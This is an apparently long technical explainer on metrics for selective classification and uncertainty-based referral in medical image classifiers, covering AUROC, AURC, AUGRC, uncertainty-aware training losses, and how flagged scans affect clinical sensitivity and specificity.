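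Plotting UPre against USen gives a precision–recall curve. The curve always ends at a UPre equal to the classifier's error rate, here 0.375, because every prediction is flagged at that point.

The risk–coverage curve plots the retained error, one minus retained accuracy, against coverage. At full coverage it equals the classifier's error rate, and it should fall as coverage shrinks. Here it falls to 0.167 and then climbs to 0.50, because the threshold then removes only correct predictions and keeps the error at rank 2. The left end of the curve is always unstable because few cases remain. According to *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025), part of the curve may be missing as coverage approaches zero.

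The last column of the table shows undetected errors as a fraction of all cases rather than of retained cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this the generalised risk. It cannot rise as the threshold becomes stricter.

### Computing the areas

The AUROC is the area under the error-detection ROC curve. For classifier E it is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.733. The AUROC also equals the fraction of pairs of one error and one correct prediction in which the error has the higher uncertainty score, with a tie counted as half. Classifier E has three errors and five correct predictions, which make 15 pairs, and the error has the higher score in 11 of them, so the fraction is 11/15 = 0.733.

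Even an ideal score usually cannot reach an AUROC of 1. If two patients have identical scans but different diagnoses, no score computed from the scan can tell the error from the correct prediction. Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, prove that a score reaches the highest possible AUROC exactly when it ranks cases by their true probability of being misclassified. Their proof covers two-class problems in which the test data come from the same population as the training data.

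The AURC is the area under the risk–coverage curve. The simplest version averages the retained error over every possible number of retained cases, from one to eight:

AURC = (0 + 0.500 + 0.333 + 0.250 + 0.200 + 0.167 + 0.286 + 0.375) / 8 = 0.264

The AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues propose as a replacement, is the area under the curve of FC / N against coverage. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.133 for classifier E. It also follows from the AUROC and the base accuracy, *a*:

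AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

For classifier E this is 0.267 × 0.625 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.375² = 0.133 again. The value is the share of all cases that are undetected errors, averaged over coverage levels. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and ranking cases at random gives half the error rate. If we draw two cases at random and use the second one's score as the threshold, the AUGRC is the probability that the first is an undetected error. The probability that both cases are errors or that the only error has the higher confidence is twice the AUGRC, although Traub and colleagues describe it as the AUGRC itself.

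The area under the precision–recall curve can also be reported, usually as average precision. For classifier E, this is the mean UPre at the three points where a new error is flagged, (1 + 1 + 0.43) / 3 = 0.81. Average precision depends heavily on the error rate. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, observe that it is typically highest early in training, when the classifier still makes many mistakes.

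### What each area rewards

AUROC does not account for base accuracy, so a classifier's AUROC can rise when it makes more errors, if the added errors are easy to detect. For example, a classifier might make 50 errors in 1,000 scans and have an AUROC of 0.80. If retraining adds 50 errors, all more uncertain than every correct prediction, and the original errors rank as before, the AUROC rises to 0.90. The AUGRC worsens from 0.0108 to 0.0140 because the second term of the formula grows by more than the first shrinks.

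AURC and AUGRC both improve as accuracy rises, sometimes so much that the uncertainty score hardly affects them. Jaeger and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. The transformer's AUROC was only slightly higher (0.949 against 0.937), but its AURC was about one sixth as large (0.00095 against 0.0056). Most of that improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 94.4% to 98.8%. A low AURC, like a high UAcc, therefore does not prove that the uncertainty score is good.

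AURC also gives great weight to the most confident errors. An error at rank *t* among N cases adds

(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)

to the AURC, because it counts towards the retained error at every coverage that includes it, and the retained error divides by fewer cases when coverage is low. With 1,000 cases, an error at rank 1 adds about 11 times as much as an error at rank 500. In the AUGRC it adds only twice as much.

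A single mislabelled scan can raise the AURC several-fold. If all 50 errors in a test set of 1,000 have the highest uncertainty scores, the AURC is 0.0013. If one of those errors instead has the lowest score, perhaps because the prediction was right and the label is wrong, the AURC rises to 0.0087. The AUROC drops only from 1 to 0.98, and the AUGRC rises from 0.0013 to 0.0022.

A heavy penalty for confident errors is hard to justify, even for a hospital that worries about silent failures. A threshold that retains 80% of cases lets through both an error at rank 1 and an error at rank 700, and the two patients are equally badly off. The extra weight on the first error comes from thresholds that retain only a handful of cases, which no hospital would use.

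### Two classifiers that swap places

Classifier F also gets three of eight predictions wrong, but at ranks 4, 5 and 7:

| | Ranks of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier E | 2, 7, 8 | 0.733 | 0.264 | 0.133 |
| Classifier F | 4, 5, 7 | 0.667 | 0.223 | 0.148 |

Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for AURC and AUGRC. E does better on AUROC and AUGRC, but F does better on AURC, entirely because of E's confident error at rank 2. AUROC and AUGRC have to agree here because both classifiers have the same accuracy, and the formula makes AUGRC fall as AUROC rises when accuracy is fixed. AUGRC therefore can't independently confirm the AUROC result, a point *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) makes about two scores computed from one model's output.

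Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10 in which AURC ranked predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout above DeepGamblers, even though DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and higher AUROC. DeepGamblers trains the network with a modified loss and learns a score for withholding a prediction. Four of its 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its risk–coverage curve. The most confident errors of both methods were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC was partly measuring the quality of the labels.

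Differences in accuracy can also make AURC and AUROC rank two methods in opposite orders, and in that case the reversal is justified. ConfidNet is a small network that learns to predict the probability a classifier gives to the true class. Its developers reported that it had a higher AUROC than the softmax maximum averaged over dropout passes, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout average had the better AURC on both datasets. The order is the same in Traub and colleagues' AUGRC results, so confident errors don't explain it.

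The choice between AURC and AUGRC often changes which confidence scores rank highest. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets and found that the top three changed on five of them when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. They ranked the scores over 500 bootstrap samples of each test set to check that chance did not explain the changes. Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert, who had recommended AURC two years earlier, co-wrote the paper.

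Some papers report excess AURC (e-AURC), which is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking at the same accuracy. Traub and colleagues cite work showing that e-AURC still depends on accuracy. Like AURC, it also gives heavy weight to confident errors.

### Differences between implementations

The AURC of classifier E is 0.264 when calculated as an average over the eight retained-set sizes. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines, as in Jaeger and colleagues' formula, gives 0.240. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) then divides by the width of the coverage range, from 1/N to 1, which would give 0.275. These differences shrink as the test set grows, but readers should still check the formulas before comparing AURC values across papers.

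AUGRC has the same problem on a smaller scale. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) notes that summing FC / N at each step, instead of joining the points with straight lines, raises AUGRC by the error rate divided by 2N, which can change a comparison between models. For classifier E, the sum gives 0.156 instead of 0.133, and only the straight-line version satisfies the formula relating AUGRC to AUROC exactly. In the sum, an error at rank *t* contributes (N − t + 1) / N², which Traub and colleagues' appendix misprints as (N − t − 1) / N².

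Computing the curve requires a rule for cases with tied scores. Jaeger and colleagues found that one published program treated tied cases as if they had an order, which adds noise to the curve. Another program let the retained error drop to zero after the last point, which favours methods whose curves end at a higher coverage. Their own program treats all cases with the same score as one step.

Rounding makes ties more common than they should be. When a logit is much larger than the others, the computer stores the softmax maximum as exactly 1, so such cases can no longer be ranked against each other. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32 bits and 0.693 with 16 bits. A new score may therefore outperform a 32-bit softmax baseline only because of the baseline's rounding error. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits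 to 64 bits, or applying temperature scaling, before the softmax step.

With cross-validation, researchers must also choose whether to pool the folds into one ranking or compute AURC separately in each fold. The Pap smear study rescales each fold's confidences with a separate temperature, so a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in different folds. Pooling can therefore give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five separate values, and the study uses the separate values for its statistical conclusions. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* likewise computes AURC and AUGRC within each fold of 1,000 images.

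### The softmax maximum as a baseline

Before 2022, researchers tested uncertainty scores in separate fields with separate baselines. Jaeger and colleagues tested them together in one benchmark, FD-Shifts. It covers six image datasets, including tissue slides from breast cancer patients (CAMELYON-17) and photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam). For each dataset, they tested on images like those in training and on changed ones. The changes included new subtypes of known classes, images from new sites, artificial damage such as blur, and classes absent from training. They used convolutional networks and vision transformers, and averaged most results over five training runs.

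None of the tested methods beat the softmax maximum across this range. The table shows AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for the convolutional networks on unchanged test data:

| Score | CAMELYON-17 | iWildCam | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax maximum | 10.1 | 62.3 | 70.2 | 5.62 |
| Softmax maximum, averaged over 50 dropout passes | 6.93 | 52.6 | 67.0 | 5.23 |
| Predictive entropy | 10.1 | 62.7 | 77.0 | 5.59 |
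| Largest logit | 10.1 | 90.2 | 87.6 | 6.38 |
| ConfidNet | 5.04 | 143 | 72.7 | 5.32 |
| DeepGamblers score | 4.08 | 101 | 89.8 | 5.39 |

On the tissue slides, ConfidNet and DeepGamblers cut the AURC by half or more, so someone with similar data has a good reason to try them. The methods did not do better consistently, and ConfidNet more than doubled the AURC on the wildlife photographs. The plain softmax maximum also did worse than its own dropout average in all four columns, although dropout worsened the results for the vision transformer on the wildlife photographs. People sometimes summarize this finding as "the softmax maximum is the best score", which is too strong given these results.

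The benchmark's one clear exception was test images from classes absent from training. On these, the largest logit and a distance-based score often did better, especially when the images looked very different from the training images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) addresses this difference by extending AURC to a pair of scores, one for detecting errors and one for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

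The main finding held when Traub and colleagues repeated the comparison with AUGRC, so it doesn't depend on AURC's flaws. No method consistently beat the softmax maximum, and averaging over dropout passes improved it in most settings.

Later evidence mostly agrees but comes from narrower tests. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) compares scores on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. The softmax maximum had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.86 in each group, against 0.80 to 0.82 for the largest logit and 0.75 to 0.77 for the energy score, which combines all the logits. On artistic renditions of the same classes, two other scores computed from the classifier's output, DOCTOR and GEN, exceeded the softmax maximum's AUROC by less than 0.001.

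*ShiftGuard* (2026) tested whether adding other signals to the softmax maximum helps, using a classifier for ten kinds of everyday images. Combining the softmax maximum with entropy changed almost nothing, since the two ranked the test images nearly identically. Adding a third signal, the distance between an image's internal features and those of known images, lowered the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.881 and raised the AURC by 59%. This was a single run with one way of combining the signals, so it doesn't rule out a better combination.

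Some newer work changes the training rather than the score. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), on recognising actions from several kinds of sensor data, still uses the maximum softmax probability as its score. It reports accuracy alongside AURC and AUROC, so readers can see whether a lower AURC comes from fewer errors or from a better ranking.

Evaluators should therefore include the maximum softmax probability, computed in 64-bit precision, in every comparison. A new score that needs more computation should outperform it on their own data before they adopt it.

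### Marking the operating point

AURC averages over all coverage levels, and half of that range is below 50%, where the system refers most of its cases. A clinic that can reread a quarter of its scans needs to know how the classifiers perform at 75% coverage. At that level, classifier E has one undetected error in eight cases and F has two, so the clinic should prefer E. But at a stricter threshold that retains only three of the eight cases, F has no undetected errors and E has one.

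Published comparisons show the same kind of disagreement. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a referral rule that did better than its rival at 50% to 70% coverage but worse at 80%, where it missed more critical cases. Its area still looked good. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, one score had the better area in a text-matching task, but the other did better by 8.2 percentage points when 10% of cases were referred. The paper describes this gap as unresolved.

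Conversely, methods with similar areas can perform differently at a given operating point. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, fixed USpe at 95% and measured the share of errors still called certain. Their score was the best by this measure in 11 of 20 experiments, although the competing methods had similar AUROC values.

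Reporting a few fixed points alongside the area is an easy improvement. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the retained error at 80% and 90% coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which identifies molecules from mass spectra, reports the coverage at a target error rate and checks on held-out data that the error stays within the target. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC when some coverage levels are irrelevant to the application. Between 75% and 100% coverage, undetected errors average 25% of all cases for classifier E and 34% for F.

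A curve with the operating point marked tells the reader more than any of these numbers alone. The point should use the threshold chosen on validation data. For the 1,000 scans from the earlier sections, the two thresholds appear at these coordinates:

| Curve (horizontal, vertical) | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ROC (1 − USpe, USen) | 0.17, 0.80 | 0.07, 0.60 |
| Precision–recall (USen, UPre) | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.30 |
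| Risk–coverage (coverage, retained error) | 0.80, 1.25% | 0.90, 2.2% |
| Generalised risk (coverage, FC / N) | 0.80, 1.0% | 0.90, 2.0% |

The risk–coverage curve suits a referral system best because its axes show the workload and the error rate among cases that are not referred. A horizontal line at the classifier's overall error rate, here 5%, shows what random referral would achieve. The point marking the original threshold also needs a confidence interval, because its error rate is estimated from only 10 errors.

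## Training and tuning a classifier on the metric

Developers can compute UAcc for any classifier, so some have tried to train classifiers to score well on it. Papers on training usually call it AvU. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss (a number that is higher when the network does worse) and adjusts the weights to lower it. This method can't use the four counts directly. If a small change in the weights moves an uncertainty score from 0.310 to 0.309 and the threshold is 0.3, no count changes, so the gradient is zero. When a score does cross the threshold, two counts jump by one, so there is no usable gradient at that point either.

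### A smooth version of the counts

Krishnan and Tickoo replace each count with a sum of quantities that vary smoothly with the network's output. Their loss is called accuracy versus uncertainty calibration (AvUC):

L = log(1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU))

This is the negative logarithm of AvU, with sums in place of counts. Each prediction adds to one sum, depending on its confidence *p* and its predictive entropy *u*:

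| Prediction | Sum | Amount added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, certain | n_AC | p × (1 − tanh u) |
| Correct, uncertain | n_AU | p × tanh u |
| Wrong, certain | n_IC | (1 − p) × (1 − tanh u) |
| Wrong, uncertain | n_IU | (1 − p) × tanh u |

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps the entropy to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is 0 when no prediction is on the wrong side of the threshold. Developers multiply this loss by a weight β and add the result to the network's ordinary loss.

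A hard threshold still determines which sum a prediction counts toward. To set it, Krishnan and Tickoo first train for a few epochs (passes through the training data) without the extra term, then place the threshold halfway between the average entropy of the correct predictions and that of the wrong ones.

A batch of four predictions shows the calculation. There are two classes, the entropies use the natural logarithm, and the threshold is 0.4:

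| Prediction | p | u | tanh u | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, certain | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.196 | 0.95 × 0.804 = 0.764 |
| Correct, uncertain | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.545 | 0.70 × 0.545 = 0.381 |
| Wrong, certain | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.10 × 0.686 = 0.069 |
| Wrong, uncertain | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.587 | 0.40 × 0.587 = 0.235 |

The loss is log(1 + 0.450 / 0.999) = 0.37. With the real counts it would be −log(2/4) = 0.69.

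The formula is also flawed because the loss can fall when the network becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. The third prediction in the batch is wrong, but raising its confidence *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 shrinks the amount added to n_IC from 0.069 to 0.009 and lowers the loss to 0.33. If *p* drops to 0.87 instead, the loss rises to 0.38. At 0.86 the entropy crosses the threshold, the prediction moves to n_IU, and the loss drops to 0.31. The gradient doesn't reflect that jump, so for a two-class model it pushes confident errors towards even higher confidence. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, this happens only above a confidence of about 0.85.

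Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, usually outweighs this effect. When *p* rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the batch's average cross-entropy increases by 0.58, while AvUC decreases by 0.04. The combined loss therefore still penalises the change unless β is above about 14, and the cardiac studies described below used weights of 0.4 to 3. But the AvUC term still weakens the penalty for confident errors, which it is meant to strengthen.

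The loss also depends on the network making errors during training. If the network classifies a whole batch correctly, n_IC and n_IU are both zero, so the loss becomes log(1 + n_AU / n_AC), and the main way to lower it is to make correct predictions more certain. AvUC could therefore increase overconfidence on a small dataset, where a deep network can fit nearly every training image.

Krishnan and Tickoo nevertheless found that using AvUC improved calibration. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, training with AvUC lowered the ECE from 4.6% to 3.4%. They also kept the original network and chose a softmax temperature that minimises AvUC on validation data, which lowered the ECE more, to 2.1%. On the most heavily corrupted images, training lowered the ECE from 31.5% to 23.2%, while adjusting the temperature lowered it only to 27.7%.

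### Tests on cardiac MR images

*Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration* (Dawood, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared AvUC with five other training methods on two tasks. The first was to predict which of 73 heart patients would respond to cardiac resynchronisation therapy, a pacemaker treatment. The second was to detect coronary artery disease in 16,022 people, 3,205 of them in the test set. *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* (Dawood, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2024) added two tasks: detecting image artefacts, and assigning scans to one of four heart diseases or a healthy group. The table compares the standard network with the same network trained with AvUC. The overconfidence error counts only the confidence bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

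| Task | Balanced accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment response (2023) | 68.8% → 70.2% | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.007 → 0.003 |
| Coronary artery disease (2023) | 70.0% → 67.3% | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| Image artefacts (2024) | 65% → 69% | 0.31 → 0.26 | 0.28 → 0.23 |
| Disease group (2024) | 74% → 81% | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

The ECE improved on all four tasks, but the overconfidence error got worse on two. Having few training errors might explain the increase on the last task, which had only 200 training volumes. Accuracy fell only on coronary artery disease, the task with by far the largest test set. That drop was statistically significant, while the gain on treatment response was not.

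In the 2023 study, the strongest competing method on coronary artery disease was Confidence Weight, which gives confident errors more weight in the ordinary loss. It raised balanced accuracy to 71.9% and lowered the ECE to 0.39. But it raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, from 0.40 to 0.59, the worst result of any method. Dawood and colleagues state that Confidence Weight reduced the ECE most on both tasks, but in their table AvUC has the lower ECE for treatment response (0.18 against 0.19), a difference within the variation between the three training runs. They conclude that the best method depends on the calibration measure.

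The 2024 study repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the ten standard networks into an ensemble. The ensemble matched AvUC's 69% balanced accuracy on artefacts with a lower ECE (0.20 against 0.26). On the disease groups, it was almost as accurate as AvUC (80%) with a similar ECE (0.15), but its overconfidence error was 0.01, compared with 0.11 for AvUC. A developer who can train and run ten networks would have little reason to use AvUC on these tasks.

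Dawood and colleagues also tested three networks designed to estimate uncertainty in a single pass. With its usual training, the best calibrated of these had an ECE of 0.14 on artefacts and 0.12 on disease groups. Adding AvUC lowered the ECE on artefacts to 0.11 but raised it on disease groups to 0.14. Neither cardiac study reports AvU, so neither shows whether the AvUC loss improved the metric it was built from.

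### The confidence-uncertainty boundary loss

Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, object that AvU sorts predictions into categories without measuring how far each one is from where it should be. A wrong prediction just on the certain side of the threshold counts the same as an extremely confident one. This is true of AvU itself, but the smooth version weights the two errors differently and can give the more confident one less weight, as in the earlier batch.

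Their alternative, CUB-Loss, starts from the range of entropies possible at a given confidence. With three classes and a confidence of 0.90, the entropy is 0.325 if the remaining 0.10 goes to one class and 0.394 if the other two classes share it equally. The loss sets a confidence boundary γ, which is 0.9 in the experiments, and measures a distance δ for each prediction:

- For a correct prediction above γ, δ is the gap between its entropy and the lowest possible entropy.
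- For a wrong prediction at or below γ, δ is the gap between its entropy and the highest possible entropy.
- For a prediction on the wrong side of γ, δ is the gap between its confidence and γ.

After rescaling the distances to run from 0 to 1, the loss adds up −log(1 − δ) over all predictions. The penalty becomes very large as δ approaches 1. The table compares the two losses for one confident error, assuming that the rescaling divides the distance by its largest possible value, 0.1:

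| Confidence in the wrong class | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added to n_IC in AvUC (two classes) | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| Boundary loss | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

The boundary loss therefore fixes the flaw for confident errors, but it still depends heavily on which side of the boundary a prediction falls. A wrong prediction with confidence 0.89 and a correct one with confidence 0.91 can both have zero loss, although their confidences barely differ. With two classes, the highest and lowest entropies are identical, so the loss ignores every prediction already on the right side.

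Xu and colleagues tested the loss with Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight. The main test used 8,483 chest X-rays in three groups: COVID-19, other pneumonia and no findings. The entropy gap in the table is the average entropy of wrong predictions minus that of correct ones.

| Network | Accuracy | AvU | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 95% | 0.43 | 0.26 |
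| Monte Carlo dropout | 93% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Bayesian network with AvUC | 84% | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Bayesian network with boundary loss | 97% | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The boundary loss has the best result in every column. AvUC lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points here, whereas accuracy rose on three of the four cardiac tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to AvUC's reliance on counts, but they used one fixed random seed, so an unlucky training run could also be responsible, as could a poorly chosen weight. The X-rays in each group came from different public collections, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude effects of the source. A network that partly recognised the source of an image would look more accurate than it would be in a clinic.

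The boundary loss raised accuracy from 81% to 85% and AvU from 0.79 to 0.84 on 754 photographs of skin lesions. On 367 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, it raised accuracy from 80% to 81% and AvU from 0.68 to 0.76. When the network trained on only a quarter of the retinal data, the loss raised accuracy from 70% to 76%, so it may also help prevent overfitting.

AvU never exceeds base accuracy in these results, so flagging nothing would have scored at least as well. Even the 0.90 on chest X-rays is below the 0.97 that the network would have scored with no flags, because it flagged roughly 600 more correct predictions than errors.

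### Tuning Monte Carlo dropout

Asgharnezhad and colleagues (2025) keep Monte Carlo dropout but use search algorithms to choose two dropout rates and the sizes of two hidden layers. They compare three algorithms. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Grey wolf and particle swarm optimisation move a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far.

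The searches minimise cross-entropy plus predictive entropy. Asgharnezhad and colleagues want high entropy for wrong predictions and low entropy for correct ones, but their printed formula adds the entropy of every prediction, so it also rewards low entropy for wrong predictions. On the synthetic data, the average entropy of the wrong predictions fell in eight of the nine tuned versions, which fits the formula better than their aim.

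Besides the synthetic data, the paper covers heart MR images for detecting myocarditis, photographs of cats and dogs, and a table of breast cancer measurements. Tuning usually raised UAcc. For one network on the heart images, UAcc rose from 94.25% to between 98.18% and 98.53%, and base accuracy rose from 97.13% to between 98.25% and 98.60%. The ECE also fell in most comparisons.

UAcc is below base accuracy in 43 of the paper's 50 results, equal to it in four and above it in three. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 1,427 heart images and 114 breast cancer cases, in which case flagged errors would outnumber flagged correct predictions by only four in one of those three results and by one in each of the other two. When UAcc is below base accuracy, a method can raise it just by flagging fewer cases, so the paper's gains in UAcc do not show that tuning made errors easier to find.

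### Higher UAcc without better ranking

Classifier E from the previous section shows how this can happen. At a threshold of 0.10, it flags two of its three errors and three of its five correct predictions, so its UAcc is 4/8 = 0.50. If training divides every uncertainty score by three, the same threshold flags the same two errors and no correct predictions, and UAcc rises to 7/8 = 0.875. The order of the predictions by uncertainty hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.733. Raising the threshold to 0.30 would have given the same result without any training.

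Something similar probably happened in the tuning study. At the highest noise level on the synthetic data, the versions tuned by grey wolf and particle swarm optimisation had the same accuracy, 92.5%, and nearly the same gap in average entropy between correct and wrong predictions (0.26 and 0.25). But both averages were higher by about the same amount with particle swarm, at 0.36 for correct and 0.61 for wrong predictions, compared with 0.23 and 0.49 with grey wolf. UAcc was 76.5% with particle swarm and 85.5% with grey wolf.

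The retinal results are harder to interpret. When Xu and colleagues balanced the training classes, accuracy was 82% with and without the boundary loss, while AvU rose from 0.61 to 0.79 with it. They conclude that the uncertainty estimates improved independently of accuracy. But the average entropy fell from 0.46 to 0.16 for correct predictions and from 1.01 to 0.56 for wrong ones, so the gap between them shrank from 0.55 to 0.40. It shrank in the other three retinal experiments too. Ranking predictions by entropy may still separate wrong from correct ones better than before, since the wrong predictions now have 3.5 times the average entropy of the correct ones instead of 2.2 times, but we can't tell from averages alone.

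The entropy gap is a poor check because rescaling changes it. After training, Xu and colleagues applied one softmax temperature to the more certain chest X-ray predictions and another to the less certain ones. The gap grew from 0.45 to 0.51, but AvU stayed at 0.90 and the ECE worsened from 0.56% to 1.00%.

The AUROC for error detection would reveal whether the ranking improved, because shifting or stretching all the scores leaves it unchanged. AUGRC would add the effect of any change in accuracy. None of the five papers includes either among its main results:

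| Paper | AvU or related measures | Calibration | Closest to error ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and Tickoo | USen and retained accuracy at many thresholds | ECE | AUROC for detecting altered or unfamiliar images |
| Dawood and colleagues, 2023 | None | ECE, Brier score and others | None |
| Dawood and colleagues, 2024 | None | ECE and others | None |
| Xu and colleagues | AvU | ECE, but not for the network without the boundary loss | Entropy gap, AUROC for unfamiliar diseases |
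| Asgharnezhad and colleagues, 2025 | UAcc | ECE | Entropy gap |

The "AUC" in the tuning study measures how well the classifier separates the classes, not how well the uncertainty score finds errors. Krishnan and Tickoo's USen curves don't show this either, since a network can raise its USen by being less certain about everything.

To test such a loss fairly, an evaluator would train the same network with and without it, using several random seeds, and report accuracy and error-detection AUROC for both. They would then set a separate threshold for each network on validation data so that both refer the same share of cases. If the network trained with the loss still makes fewer errors on the test cases it doesn't refer, the improvement can't come from a shift in its scores relative to a fixed threshold.

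## Evaluating classifiers for medical images

A clinic considering a classifier needs to know how many cases will go to a doctor, how many errors will remain among the rest, and which diseases those errors involve. At the original threshold, a radiologist rereads 200 of the 1,000 scans. The system decides the other 800 and gets 10 wrong, with nine false alarms and one missed tumour. Nine missed tumours and one false alarm would be much worse for patients, but the four counts summed over all scans would be the same.

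Medical papers usually report sensitivity and specificity for the disease instead of USen and USpe. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients a test identifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy. Neither definition covers a scan flagged as uncertain, because the system has not made a diagnosis. The evaluator has to decide how to count these scans, and that choice can greatly change the result.

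### Flagged cases in sensitivity and specificity

Of the 1,000 scans, 100 show malignant tumours. The threshold flags 89 of these and 111 of the 900 benign scans. The table gives the clinical figures for different ways of counting the flagged scans. The last two rows assume a reader who is equally accurate on benign and malignant scans.

| Treatment of the 200 flagged scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
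|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier decides them anyway | 70 / 100 = 70% | 880 / 900 = 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Excluded | 10 / 11 = 90.9% | 780 / 789 = 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Counted as errors | 10 / 100 = 10% | 780 / 900 = 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Resolved by a reader who is right 90% of the time | 90.1% | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| Resolved by a reader who is right 80% of the time | 81.2% | 96.5% | 95.0% |

Excluding the flagged scans raises sensitivity from 70% to 90.9%, although the classifier finds no additional tumours. The new figure is based on only 11 of the 100 tumours, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 62% to 98%. A stricter threshold could raise sensitivity to 100% by leaving only one obvious tumour in the calculation. A paper that excludes flagged cases should therefore report coverage, the share of cases kept, separately for diseased and healthy patients. Here, coverage is 11% for diseased patients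 and 88% for healthy ones.

Counting flagged scans as errors understates how many tumours the clinic detects, because a radiologist will find many of the tumours in those scans. But it does show that the system alone finds only 10 out of 100 tumours.

The reader rows describe the whole service, so they are the most useful for a clinic, provided that the assumed accuracy is realistic. If the reader is right on a share *r* of flagged cases, overall accuracy is

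(TC + r × (TU + FU)) / N

Referral improves overall accuracy only if *r*, the reader's accuracy on the flagged scans, exceeds FU / (TU + FU), which equals 1 − UPre. UPre is 0.20 here, so a reader who is right on 80% of the flagged scans leaves overall accuracy unchanged. That reader still finds 11 more tumours than the classifier, but also raises about 11 more false alarms. An evaluator shouldn't assume that readers will be as accurate as usual on flagged scans, since these may be hard for people too.

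In a screening programme, a flagged patient may go straight to further tests. The flag then has the same effect as a positive result, so the evaluator should count it as one. Sensitivity becomes 99% and specificity 86.7%.

### Two networks that disagree about a brain scan

*Automated identification of uncertain cases in deep learning-based classification of dopamine transporter SPECT* (Budenkotte, Apostolova et al., 2023) describes a system that flags uncertain cases in a type of scan that helps to diagnose Parkinson's disease. SPECT imaging shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. Here the tracer binds to dopamine transporters in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and a reduced signal suggests that nerve cells are dying. Five networks classify each scan as normal or reduced by majority vote.

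Budenkotte and colleagues use two more ensembles of five networks to decide whether to flag the scan. They trained one to miss as few reduced scans as possible and the other to raise as few false alarms as possible. They did this by weighting the training loss and by filling the training batches with 11 scans of one class for every scan of the other. They also changed the voting so that two of five votes are enough for "reduced" in the first ensemble and for "normal" in the second. The two ensembles should agree on a clear scan, but on a borderline scan the first will tend to output "reduced" and the second "normal", and the system flags the scan because they disagree.

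All the networks were trained on 1,250 scans from one hospital in Hamburg. There were three test sets: 490 more scans from the same collection, 640 from the same hospital but a different type of camera, and 645 from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI). The counts for the last two sets in the table are reconstructed from the published percentages, and the intervals are calculated from the counts.

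| | Same collection | Different camera | PPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 490 | 640 | 645 |
| Base accuracy | 98.0% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| Scans flagged | 21 (4.3%) | 25 (3.9%) | 42 (6.5%) |
| Errors flagged | 9 of 10 | 20 of 38 | 12 of 13 |
| 95% interval for USen | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.37 to 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Accuracy, flagged scans excluded | 99.8% | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy, flagged scans counted as errors | 95.5% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

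The results in the first and third columns are impressive, with one unflagged error remaining in each. Budenkotte and colleagues re-examined the error in the Hamburg collection and found that its reference label was doubtful.

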